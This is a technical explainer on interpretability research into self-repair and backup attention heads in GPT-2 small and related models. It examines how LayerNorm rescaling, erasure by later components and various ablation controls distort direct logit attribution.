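The second bracket is the score that would remain at the old scale, so rescaling can only enlarge what is left. When Gong and colleagues zeroed the three primary heads in GPT-2 small, a margin of 0.055 would have remained if everything else had stayed fixed. The scale would have had to shrink by a factor of about 42 to turn that into the observed margin of 2.290. Rescaling alone therefore can't have preserved the answer, but it can still inflate the backups' attributions.

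### Why the scale usually falls

The normalisation scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream, once each vector's average has been subtracted. If c is a head's output and q is the rest of the stream, then

|c + q|² = |c|² + |q|² + 2 c · q

Zero ablation leaves only |q|², so the stream gets shorter unless the head's output pointed strongly against everything else. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, especially when a head has a large direct effect, because other components are then probably predicting the same token. A replacement output from another text is unlikely to align with the stream in the same way, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

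They tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which is unrelated to the backup head of the same number in GPT-2 small. They ablated it on a million tokens from The Pile and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This order makes sense because a resampled output is as long as a normal one, an average of many outputs tends to be shorter, and a zero vector adds nothing.

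These percentages show the direction of the change but not its size, and Rushing and Nanda chose the head because it showed the effect well. The size also depends on the head. For head 11.3 in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale more than the other two methods did, but for another head in the same layer, all three had similar effects.

### How large the effect is

To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair more generally, Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in several models and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs. They attributed the remaining self-repair to LayerNorm. For each token, they divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. In many layers of most models, the average was around 30%.

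Rushing and Nanda warn that the 30% figure is evidence that the effect exists but not a precise measure of it. Capping strongly affects the average. For example, if normalisation restored 5%, −20% and 200% of the direct effect on three tokens, capping each value between 0% and 100% would lower the average from 62% to 35%. They add that the 30% could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

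The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, including 0.15 from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

The effect seems to be smaller for the margin between Mary and John. In the six Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, normalisation restored 1% to 15% of the contribution they removed. One likely reason is that the gain from rescaling is proportional to the score, and the margin between two names is usually smaller than the gap between the right token and an average one.

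In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far attribution at a fixed scale departs from the exact direct effect in GPT-2 small. They computed the exact effect by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream, recomputing the final LayerNorm and measuring the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, the two quantities differed on average by 49% of the exact effect's average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

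The average covers all 144 heads, most of which have small direct effects, so it doesn't show that the primary heads' attributions are wrong by half. According to the formula, zeroing a head that adds nothing to the logit still changes the logit by (S/S′ − 1) times the logit's value, so the error can be larger than the attribution. The error nearly disappears for a head that supplies almost all of the logit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* similarly states that concerns about projections that ignore normalisation "are not dire".

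Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 small in which a constant replaces the scale in every LayerNorm. The discrepancy in this version was necessarily zero, because the divisor never changes. Ablating this model's primary heads would show whether the backup heads take over without any rescaling, though fine-tuning might have changed the backup heads too.

### The four-part example again

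In the toy model from the first section, the intact stream was (3, −3, 3, −3) and the scale was 3. Removing head A leaves (0, −2, 2, 0), whose standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. No other component changes its output, but every attribution depends on which scale one uses:

| Component | Intact run (÷ 3) | A removed, old scale (÷ 3) | A removed, new scale (÷ 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
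| Head B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Head N | −0.67 | −0.67 | −1.41 |
| Everything else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Margin (before rounding) | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.41 |

The actual margin after the ablation is 1.41, whereas a fixed scale gives 0.67. Head B's attribution more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.71, although B still writes (1, 0, 0, −1). Anyone who saw only the two attributions might mistake B for a backup head.

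The example exaggerates the effect for clarity. Head A supplies so much of the stream's length that the scale falls by 53%, compared with around 5% for the last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Part of the fall comes from A's last entry, −3, which did not contribute to the answer but did increase the scale.

Rescaling also makes head N's attribution more negative, from −0.67 to −1.41, because dividing by a smaller number moves every attribution away from zero. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads' attributions become less negative when the primary heads are missing. A smaller scale would therefore hide some of that change, while exaggerating the increase for a backup head that already supports the answer.

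### Backups that cannot respond

In GPT-2 small, backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 run too early to be affected by removing the primary heads, so any change in their attributions must come from the scale factor in the final normalisation.

Researchers can use this to measure the rescaling. On any one sentence, 9.0's attribution after the ablation divided by its attribution before must equal S/S′. If the attribution goes from 0.040 to 0.042, the ratio is 1.05. The attributions of the embeddings, everything in layers 0 to 8 and the other remaining heads in layer 9 must change by the same factor. If any of them changes by a different factor, there is a mistake in the calculation.

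Gong and colleagues found that the backups' outputs were 15% larger on average once all three primaries were removed. The outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 did not grow, because these heads come too early in the model to be affected by the removal. If the 15% is a plain average over all eight backups, the outputs of the other six must have grown by about 20% on average.

Earlier LayerNorms also matter for these six. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, one at the input of each attention layer and MLP and one at the end. Removing 9.6 and 9.9 changes the scale and content of what the layer 10 heads receive, and both changes can affect what those heads write. Holding only the final scale fixed doesn't remove this influence.

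### Freezing every scale

Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could have produced their evidence for backup heads. They recorded the scale of every LayerNorm in the intact run, then repeated the ablations with all the scales held at those values. Before the ablations, they checked the method by running the intact model with the recorded scales, which reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

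They tested conditional growth, which is how much the effect of ablating a head increases once the primaries are gone. With the scales frozen, the documented backups kept about 81% of their growth, which fell from 0.076 to 0.062. Average growth for the other heads fell from roughly zero to −0.030.

The other heads' growth fell as well, so the backups stood out more clearly. The score for picking them out, which is the proportion of pairs of one backup and one other head in which the backup ranks higher, rose from 0.941 to 0.983. With 8 backups and 133 other heads there are 1,064 pairs, so the number in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18. When the researchers also froze the average that each LayerNorm subtracts, the score was 0.978.

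This is strong evidence that rescaling didn't create the backups' conditional growth. But it doesn't show that 81% of the rise in the backups' attribution is genuine and 19% is rescaling. Conditional growth measures the effect of ablating a head on the whole next-word distribution, not just the two names, and includes the responses of later components. It also uses squared effects, so a 5% larger effect raises the score by about 10%. The control also froze all 25 scales, while attribution divides by only the last one.

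### Freezing the scale in a gradient

Researchers also freeze LayerNorm when they estimate the importance of components from gradients, which measure how the score responds to a very small change in each component. An ordinary gradient includes the change in LayerNorm's scale, which can make an important head look irrelevant.

Head A in the toy model is an extreme case. Shrinking its output by 1% lowers the projection of the stream from 6 to 5.96 and the scale from 3 to about 2.98. The margin stays at 2, so head A's gradient-based importance is zero, even though its attribution is 1.33. If we hold the scale constant, the gradient multiplied by the head's output equals the attribution.

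Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, use this freeze in a method called GIM. They run the model normally and hold the scale constant only during the backward pass that computes gradients. GIM also changes how gradients pass through attention and through multiplications. With all three changes, it scored 2.24 for the quality of the circuits it found on a benchmark version of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.20 for a similar method that uses ordinary gradients.

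Edin and colleagues tested each change separately by removing it and using the method to rank the words of an input by importance. They then measured how much the model's prediction suffered when they deleted the top-ranked words. A good ranking should produce a large drop. On a set of yes/no questions, removing the freeze lowered this measure from 0.69 to 0.36 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In a Qwen model with 3 billion, removing the freeze improved it on five of six datasets, but worsened a second measure on five of the six. The second measure tests whether the top-ranked words alone are enough to preserve the prediction. The freeze usually helps, but it doesn't improve every result.

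GIM's freeze can reveal a primary head whose importance an ordinary gradient underestimates, but it leaves the model's outputs unchanged and involves no comparison before and after an ablation. Gong and colleagues instead changed the ablated run itself, so their control tests how other heads behave once the primary heads are ablated, in a model that normalises differently from the original.

### Reporting attributions under both scales

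Gong and colleagues divided the attributions in their balance sheet by each run's own scale. The increase in the backups' total from 0.567 to 1.680 therefore combines changes in what the heads write with the effect of rescaling. The totals alone don't show how far the scale fell, but it is easy to calculate what different falls would imply, assuming the same fall on every sentence:

| Fall in the scale | Backups' total after ablation, at the intact scale | Share of the reported rise due to rescaling |
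|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.60 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.51 | 15% |
| 20% | 1.34 | 30% |
| 66% | 0.57 | 100% |

Only a fall of about two thirds would account for the whole rise, or for head 10.6 tripling from 0.07 to 0.21. A fall that large seems implausible, but assuming 20% rather than 5% noticeably changes the estimate of how much of the answer the backups supply.

Reporting the attributions under both scales would settle the matter without another run of the model:

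1. Save every component's output and the final scale in the intact run and in the ablated run.
2. Project each output from the ablated run onto the answer direction.
3. Divide the result once by S and once by S′.
4. Do this for each sentence separately before averaging, because the ratio of the scales varies between sentences.

If c and c′ are a head's outputs before and after the ablation and d is the answer direction, the change in its attribution then splits into two parts:

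change = (c′ − c) · d / S + c′ · d · (1/S′ − 1/S)

The term with c′ − c is the change in what the head writes towards the answer, and the rest is rescaling. For head B in the toy model, these two parts are 0 and 0.37, so B has not taken over anything. For a real backup head in layer 10 or 11, most of the change in attribution should come from the term with c′ − c.

The attributions divided by S′ add up to the ablated model's margin, so they are suitable for breaking that margin down by component. Those divided by S are better for deciding whether a head has started to contribute more to the answer. The difference between the two totals is normalisation's contribution to the margin, about 0.75 logits in the toy model.

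Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, since zero ablation can change the length of the stream the most. Either would reduce the problem, but freezing also removes a response that the real model has. Neither scale fully captures that response, because a component can change the margin without writing along the answer direction. Baroni and colleagues studied neurons in GPT-2 medium that regulate the model's confidence mainly by changing the final scale. Ablating the three strongest increased the original model's error but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. If neurons like these responded to the loss of the primaries, their own attributions could stay near zero while every other attribution changed. Listing S and S′ next to the attributions would at least make such a change visible.

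## Contributions that later components erase

A head's attribution in the intact model can overstate its contribution even when the normalisation scale stays the same. Later components may read the head's output and write part of it back with the opposite sign. Direct logit attribution gives the head a large positive score and the later components a negative one, although the two mostly cancel. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the margin falls by less than the head's score, which looks like self-repair.

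### A head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that a transformer computes far more values than its residual stream has entries, and speculated that some components free up space by clearing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers of eight heads each and a residual stream of 512 entries (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2024).

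To track how much of a component's output b remained in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio:

ratio = a · b / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means that the stream a contains all of a head's output b, and 0 means that it contains none. Suppose the head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (2, 3). The ratio is 4/4 = 1. If another component then adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 3) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

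Across 300 random samples of the model's training text, the ratio for head 0.2 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction to 0.2's output. Together, these six removed a median of 90.7% of it, with the middle half of cases ranging from 70% to 113%.

The researchers then tested whether the six heads were responding to 0.2. They subtracted 0.2's output from the value input of the layer 2 heads, which determines what a head copies but not where it attends. Every other part of the model still received the original output. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading 0.2's output. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components erase 0.2's output too.

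Erasure distorts attribution only if it happens along the answer direction. Janiak and colleagues measured attribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples of text. They compared the attribution of head 0.2 with that of the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on 0.2. The correlation was −0.702 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads removed about 0.61 of each logit attributed to 0.2.

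An ordinary attribution chart would barely show this erasure. An earlier forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* also made the comparison using the erasing heads' whole output, and the correlation was only −0.159. One likely reason is that these heads also have other effects, which hide the erasure in their total scores.

### Prompts chosen to mislead

Janiak and colleagues next looked for tokens whose rows of the unembedding matrix point the same way as head 0.2's usual output. They chose four and, for each, wrote a prompt on which the model predicts that token. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than the logit for "top". On the others, the model predicts "State" after "Michigan", "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and a double underscore after the start of a Python method definition.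 Head 0.2 had a substantial positive direct logit attribution on all four.

The researchers replaced head 0.2's input with unrelated text of the same length 300 times, and its attribution hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. According to the forum version, it resembles a head that carries information about position. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the input to the head with the highest attribution on each prompt, and the attribution of those heads changed a great deal.

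The replacement test shows that head 0.2 isn't using the content of the prompt, but a constant push towards "bottom" would still raise the margin if nothing erased it. The case for a small net effect therefore depends on later components cancelling that push, which they did only partly on ordinary text. Janiak and colleagues don't report how much the model's actual margin falls on the four prompts when head 0.2 is removed. They also picked the tokens to make attribution fail, so the examples give little evidence of how often it fails.

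They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers and combining attribution with activation patching. The Mary and John experiments already do the first, because their names are random. But averaging doesn't help when a later component erases part of the answer itself. If a primary head writes towards whichever name is right and an MLP undoes some of that, the head's score is positive and the MLP's is negative in every sentence.

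### What erasure does to a primary's score

In a hypothetical example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If zeroing the early component also reduces the later contribution to zero, the logit falls by only 0.3x. Their formula counts the remaining 0.7x as self-repair, although no component has started adding to the logit. They call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression in the negative heads produces a similar result.

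Measuring only the effect of an ablation can't distinguish erasure from a takeover. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x normally equals the input u:

- With erasure, f is always −x, so the output is always 0.
- With self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and u once x has changed, so the output is always u.

Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the self-repairing model had an answer to preserve.

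In GPT-2 small, the primary heads' combined attribution was 2.519 logits, and the rest of the model gained 2.235 logits when those heads were removed. Suppose that later components had been erasing 30% of what the primary heads wrote (an invented figure). The primary heads' net contribution would then have been 1.76 logits, and about a third of the apparent repair would be the end of that erasure. The totals alone are even consistent with the extreme case in which the whole gain came from erasure ending. The rest of the model would then have been contributing 2.290 logits all along, offset by 2.235 logits of erasure.

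The backup heads are unlikely to erase the primaries' output this way. An attention head can copy or invert only information at the positions it attends to. The primaries write the answer at the last token, "to", so a backup could erase it as the GELU-4L heads do only if it attended to that token. The backups attend to the names, and McDougall and colleagues' experiments suggest that losing the primaries changes how much attention each name gets. MLPs are better candidates for erasing the primaries' output because they work directly on the residual stream at the last token.

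### Neurons that erase

Rushing and Nanda looked for erasure in individual MLP neurons. In Pythia-160M, they resample-ablated head 10.11 and kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP compensated most. For each of these tokens, they picked the neuron that compensated most. On many tokens, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.

The MLP as a whole nearly always raised the right token's logit in the intact model. A chart with one bar per MLP would therefore show its positive contribution growing, which looks like a takeover even when the change comes from a neuron that has stopped erasing earlier contributions. The sign of a whole layer's attribution isn't enough to distinguish a takeover from a loss of erasure.

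To see how concentrated the compensation was, they ablated one head in each of four models and kept the 2% of tokens on which that head had its largest direct effect. On more than 40% of these tokens in Llama-7B, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

This result partly reflects Rushing and Nanda's choice of the top neuron separately for each token. The largest of 11,008 noisy changes will tend to look sizeable even without a dedicated mechanism. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last MLP change by small amounts that largely cancel. The top neurons' gains can therefore add up to more than the whole MLP's. In three of the models, most of the top neurons typically lowered the right token's logit before the ablation, as erasing neurons should, but in Llama-7B only the top one did.

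The neurons also differ between prompts. On the tokens where the model compensated most for losing head 10.11, no single neuron was among the top ten more than 16% of the time. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons may handle different kinds of erasure, perhaps by suppressing groups of related tokens. A short list of neurons from other text would therefore not be a reliable way to block anti-erasure on the Mary and John sentences. Holding whole MLPs at their intact outputs would be safer, although it would also block their other responses.

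The weights of newer models provide some evidence that erasure is widespread. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared neurons' input weights with their output weights. In later layers, most neurons had output weights that pointed partly opposite to their input weights, so they tend to reduce the signal they respond to. The comparison covers gated neurons, which GPT-2 doesn't have, and it doesn't measure how much of any particular answer the neurons remove.

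### Erasure or a shared cause

Rushing and Nanda reserve the word "erasure" for cases in which the later component responds to the earlier one. Two components can also oppose each other because a third component, further upstream, drives both. Suppose that a writer adds 1.0 to the margin, its opponent adds −0.7, and the rest of the model adds 2.0:

| | Writer | Opponent | Rest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
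| Intact model, either case | 1.0 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Writer removed, opponent was erasing it | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Writer removed, both had a shared cause | 0 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The attributions in the intact model are the same whether a later component (the opponent) erases an earlier one's (the writer's) contribution or both respond to a shared cause. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because a shared cause can make the two scores rise and fall together just as erasure does. Ablating the writer distinguishes the cases. It leaves everything upstream unchanged, including any shared cause, so the opponent's output can change only if it depends on the writer. The opponent's attribution should be measured at the normalisation scale of the intact model.

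The dependence may still run through other components. Janiak and colleagues tested the direct route by subtracting the writer's output from the opponent's input alone. If removing the writer's output everywhere changes the opponent's output, but removing it only from the opponent's input does not, the effect passes through components between them.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes what may be opposition without erasure. The models it studied learn labels from examples in the prompt. Late heads copy a label to the output, while the final MLPs favour the label that has appeared most often. When these labels differ, the MLPs have a negative attribution for the one the heads copied. If the MLPs respond only to how common each label is, they will still favour the most common one after the heads are removed, so there will be no anti-erasure.

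### Repair outside the attention heads

Attributing the answer only to heads misses any repair by MLPs. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 in a Chinchilla model, almost all of the response came from MLPs, so a chart of head contributions would not have shown why the margin held up.

In GPT-2 small, the contribution from everything except the heads fell only slightly, from 0.261 to 0.218, when Gong and colleagues removed the primaries. This makes a large net gain from the MLPs unlikely. If the MLPs had been erasing 61% of the primaries' attribution, as the six heads did in GELU-4L, removing the primaries would have ended that erasure and added about 1.5 logits. Other contributions outside the heads would then have had to fall by slightly more than that to produce the small drop observed.

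The MLPs' changes could still cancel if some MLPs add less support for "Mary" without the primaries' output to build on, while others stop erasing. The total is also averaged over sentences, so the MLPs could repair the margin in some and reduce it in others. Listing the change in each of the 12 MLPs for each sentence, at the intact scale, would show whether either happens.

The amount of erasure measured also depends on the score. If a later component lowers both names' logits equally, the margin between them doesn't change, but the single logit that McGrath and colleagues tracked falls by the full amount. This may be one reason MLPs matter more in their results than in the Mary and John experiments.

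### Attempts to correct the scores

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that Janiak and colleagues did not propose a corrected version of attribution. Oskin follows their advice by using attribution to choose components and ablation to test them. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring components (individual MLP neurons or attention-head channels). The predicted token's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the summed scores, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but the percentages combine the effects of takeover, anti-erasure and rescaling.

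Oskin also found that, in the median of eighteen models, contributions against the predicted token totaled seven times the net contribution. Measuring each prediction against the net, instead of the sum of all absolute contributions, reduced the number of components needed to reach 90% from 23,971 to 53 in the main model. This shortens the list but doesn't change any individual score, so a head whose output later components erase still gets full credit.

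Comparing scores with ablations can also mislead readers about how much erasure there is. In a small test with one document and ten decisions, *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found no correlation between the direct logit attribution of 1,600 heads and the exact effect of patching each one. Erasure could contribute to such a mismatch, but so could any other effect a head has through later components.

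Methods that pass credit backwards come closer to correcting for this. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) starts with each component's direct contribution, divides it among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this through the network. In Rushing and Nanda's example, if the later component's input came entirely from the early one, its −0.7x would be added to the early component's x, giving the early component a score of 0.3x.

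The division is unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because each input is divided by a sum close to zero. The method therefore sets a minimum size for the denominator, which keeps the shares from becoming extremely large, but the credit no longer adds up exactly. Oskin cites a recursive method that ranked components no better than chance without such a minimum. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also passes credit backwards from the logits, acknowledges that its method misses suppressive components such as GPT-2 small's negative heads.

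Even a perfect version of backward credit would describe only the run it was computed on. It could better estimate the primary heads' net contribution in the intact model, but it couldn't predict what a backup head would write after those heads were removed.

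## Testing whether the backup heads carry the answer

Attribution shows that the backup heads write more towards the right name once the primary heads are gone, but the margin may not depend on what they write, because other components might have kept it up without them. To test this, Gong and colleagues first removed the backup heads and then prevented them from responding.

### Removing both groups

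They zero-ablated the heads one at a time and in groups, and measured how far the margin fell from its intact value of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads hurts performance only slightly while the other group still works, but removing both lowers performance by almost twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. For random sets of heads of the same size, the combined drop was close to the sum of the individual drops.

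Removing the backup heads therefore lowers the margin by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 after the primary heads are removed (1.30 − 0.28). The backups' attribution at that point is 1.68, so the rest of the model makes up for about 0.66 of their loss. With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, half its original value, so there must be other sources of the answer.

Removing only the primaries can make them look useless. In *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for running interpretability experiments, mean ablation of the three primaries raised the margin slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) repeated the group removals with 128 pairs of names, eight prompt forms and two kinds of ablation, and again found that the backups matter more when the primaries are weakened.

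However, a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses doesn't prove that the backups change what they write. Suppose the primaries as a group always add 1 to the margin, the backups as a group always add 1, and a later component adds another 1 whenever exactly one of the two groups is missing. The margin is then 2 with both groups, 2 with either one, and 0 with neither. The joint loss is 2 and the separate losses are 0, even though the backups never changed what they wrote and the later component did all the compensating.

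### Preventing the backups from responding

Freezing the backups' outputs can distinguish these cases. Gong and colleagues removed the primaries and held each backup's output at the last token at its value from the intact run. The backups then kept contributing what they normally would but couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing them would not lower the margin in the imaginary model above, but in GPT-2 small it lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

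The reported losses imply the following margins:

| Primaries | Backups | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 2.57 |
| Working | Removed | 2.27 |
| Removed | Free to respond | 2.29 |
| Removed | Frozen at their intact outputs | 1.72 |
| Removed | Removed | 1.27 |

The drop from 2.29 to 1.72 measures how much the backups' response contributes, and the further drop to 1.27 measures how much their ordinary output contributes once the primaries are gone.

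The loss from freezing is 0.57, about half the 1.11 rise in attribution. The backups' combined attribution in the intact model is also 0.57, but this is a coincidence, because freezing leaves the intact contribution in place and removes only the change.

Gong and colleagues don't explain the gap, but responses from later components probably account for much of it. When the frozen layer 10 backups write less towards "Mary", negative head 11.10 has less to suppress, and unfrozen heads in layer 11 may copy the name more. Late heads can affect each other strongly in this way. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened 9.6 and 9.9 but left 10.7 free to respond, head 11.10 responded little and irregularly. When they controlled 10.7 along with the primaries, 11.10's response became almost four times as steep.

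The normalisation scale contributes less. Freezing a head's output doesn't undo the enlargement from dividing by a smaller scale, but a 5% fall in the scale would lower the expected loss only from 1.11 to about 1.08.

The estimated size of the backup heads' role therefore depends on how it is measured. Removing the primary heads increased the rest of the model's contribution by 2.235 logits. The backup heads account for half of this increase when measured by direct logit attribution, but only a quarter when measured by freezing them, because other components compensate when the backups are frozen.

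The control for this experiment is weak. Freezing random sets of eight heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four prompt seeds, so a loss of 0.57 isn't far outside the range of the random sets. Some of those sets may have included a responsive head such as 10.7. Many more random sets, drawn from outside the known circuit, would give a better baseline.

A large freezing loss also doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups. Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads whose output size correlated most closely with that of the primaries in the intact model. The loss was 1.97, more than three times the loss for the documented backups, although only three of the eight were documented backups. Freezing a negative head can also lower the margin, because the head then keeps suppressing "Mary" when it would otherwise have stopped.

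### Conditional co-ablation

These tests need a list of backups to begin with. Gong and colleagues devised conditional co-ablation to produce one, given only the primaries. For each remaining head, they

1. ablate the head in the intact model and record the change in every token's logit,
2. ablate the primaries, then ablate the head as well and record the further change,
3. reduce each set of changes to a single number, its size,
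4. subtract the size in the intact model from the size without the primaries.

If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, then

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. The size is thus the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. A change that shifts every logit equally has size zero, as it should.

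Suppose only two words are possible, each with probability 0.5. In the intact model, ablating a head lowers one word's logit by 0.2, a change of size 0.01. With the primary heads removed, ablating the same head lowers that logit by 1.0, a change of size 0.25. The head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head whose ablation has an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

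Ranking heads by the difference between their effect sizes with and without the primaries picked out the documented backups better than ranking them by either effect size alone. AUC measures how well a ranking picks out these backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking by effect size gave an AUC of 0.603 in the intact model and 0.758 without the primaries, while ranking by the difference gave 0.941. A gradient-based method showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.665, 0.779 and 0.938.

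The difference also includes every way in which a head's effect can depend on the primaries. With three primaries, a head can interact with each one, each pair, and all three together, which makes seven terms. Conditional co-ablation measures their sum without computing each one separately. Adding up only the three interactions with single primaries took twice as many model runs and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927.

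### Why a dormant backup is hard to see

Gong and colleagues use a small model to prove that some measurements of the intact model can't distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. Let q be 1 while the primaries work and 0 after their removal. Let b be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless someone ablates it, and let w be a pattern of logits that favours the answer. The model computes

logits = rest + [q + (1 − q) · b] × w

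While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly adjusting it changes anything. Suppose a second head is just as active but doesn't appear in the equation at all. In the intact model, the two heads would have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, so any score computed from these three quantities would be the same for both. Direct logit attribution wouldn't distinguish them either, since neither head adds anything to the answer.

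When q is 0, the bracket equals b and the backup supplies all of w. Ablating the backup then removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing. Ablating these two heads has different effects only in the model without its primaries.

GPT-2 small's backup heads are partly active in the intact model, and other information from that model can identify them without ablation. Ranking heads by how much they attend from the last token to the correct name gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than conditional co-ablation. The proof therefore shows that a backup could be hidden from certain scores, but not that these backups were. Ranking by attention requires knowing in advance what a backup should attend to, and it can't show that a head responds to anything.

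The new ranking is also less precise than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Its top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty include six. Ranking by the ratio of the two sizes instead of their difference puts all eight backups in the top twenty, but the ratio is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also froze heads one at a time on new prompts and compared the resulting losses with the scores. When they removed the name movers, the rank correlation averaged 0.20. Across four kinds of primary heads, including those that detect repeated tokens, it averaged 0.12. The score only weakly predicts how much repair an individual head provides.

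### Ranking by the change in attribution

Ranking heads by how much their attribution changes when the primary heads are removed is the simpler method, and it recovers the documented backup heads better, with an AUC of 0.971 against 0.941. But the comparison favours attribution, because the labels came from a similar measurement.

Gong and colleagues therefore compared the rankings by intervention. They removed the primaries together with each ranking's top eight heads, and measured how far the margin was, on average, from its value after removing the primaries and the documented backups. A smaller distance means a closer match:

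| Eight heads removed with the primaries | Distance in margin |
|---|---|
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.99 |
| Random heads | 1.24 |
| Top eight by change in attribution | 1.33 |

The heads chosen by attribution matched the documented backups no better than random heads did. One likely reason is that their top eight repeatedly included negative head 10.7.

Conditional co-ablation did better, but its distance of 0.99 is still large relative to the average margin of 1.27 after the documented removal. Its advantage is clearer in the full next-word distribution, where its divergence from the documented removal was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

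Freezing ranks the selection methods differently. With the primaries removed, freezing the eight heads chosen by attribution lowered the margin by 1.62, compared with 0.90 for those chosen by conditional co-ablation. This is expected if the attribution ranking finds any head that helps keep the margin up, including those that only suppress the answer less than before. So although the ranking accounts well for the margin, it is a poor way to decide which heads have taken over.

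### Labels that don't depend on removing the primaries

The five weak name-copying heads that Gong and colleagues selected from the intact model offer a fairer test. The two rankings nearly tie on these heads, with AUCs of 0.985 for the change in attribution and 0.983 for conditional co-ablation. With five listed heads and 136 others, that difference amounts to one or two pairs out of 680. The way the documented backups were labeled may therefore partly explain attribution's lead on them.

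The five heads also outdid their matched controls on two measures besides attribution:

| After removing the primaries | Five listed heads | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in attribution | +0.187 | +0.047 |
| Further loss of margin from ablating them | +0.197 | −0.062 |
| Loss of margin from freezing them | +0.514 | +0.134 |

If +0.187 is the total rise in attribution for all five heads, it looks too small to explain the freezing loss. If it is the average per head, the total rise is 0.94 and the freezing loss is about 55% of that, close to the 51% for the documented backups. The second reading seems more likely.

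The result doesn't depend much on the exact list. Gong and colleagues varied the cut-offs to make 20 versions of it, and conditional co-ablation had an AUC between 0.970 and 0.992 on all of them. Ranking heads by their ablation effect in the intact model never had an AUC above 0.483, which is slightly worse than chance.

The two heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed as backups, 11.1 and 11.6, are good candidates to add to the list. The evidence is better for 11.6, which also responded clearly in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. For 11.1, the group averages don't show how much of the response was its own. The selection also favours heads that already attend to the right name, so it may miss a backup like 11.2, which attends more to the wrong name until the primaries are gone.

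### Supplying the right primaries

In the control with matched triples of wrong heads, the AUC fell from about 0.94 to about 0.40. This control tests conditional co-ablation, not the change in attribution. Projecting the heads' outputs in the same ablated runs would show whether the backups' attribution also depends on which heads are missing, but this has not been tested.

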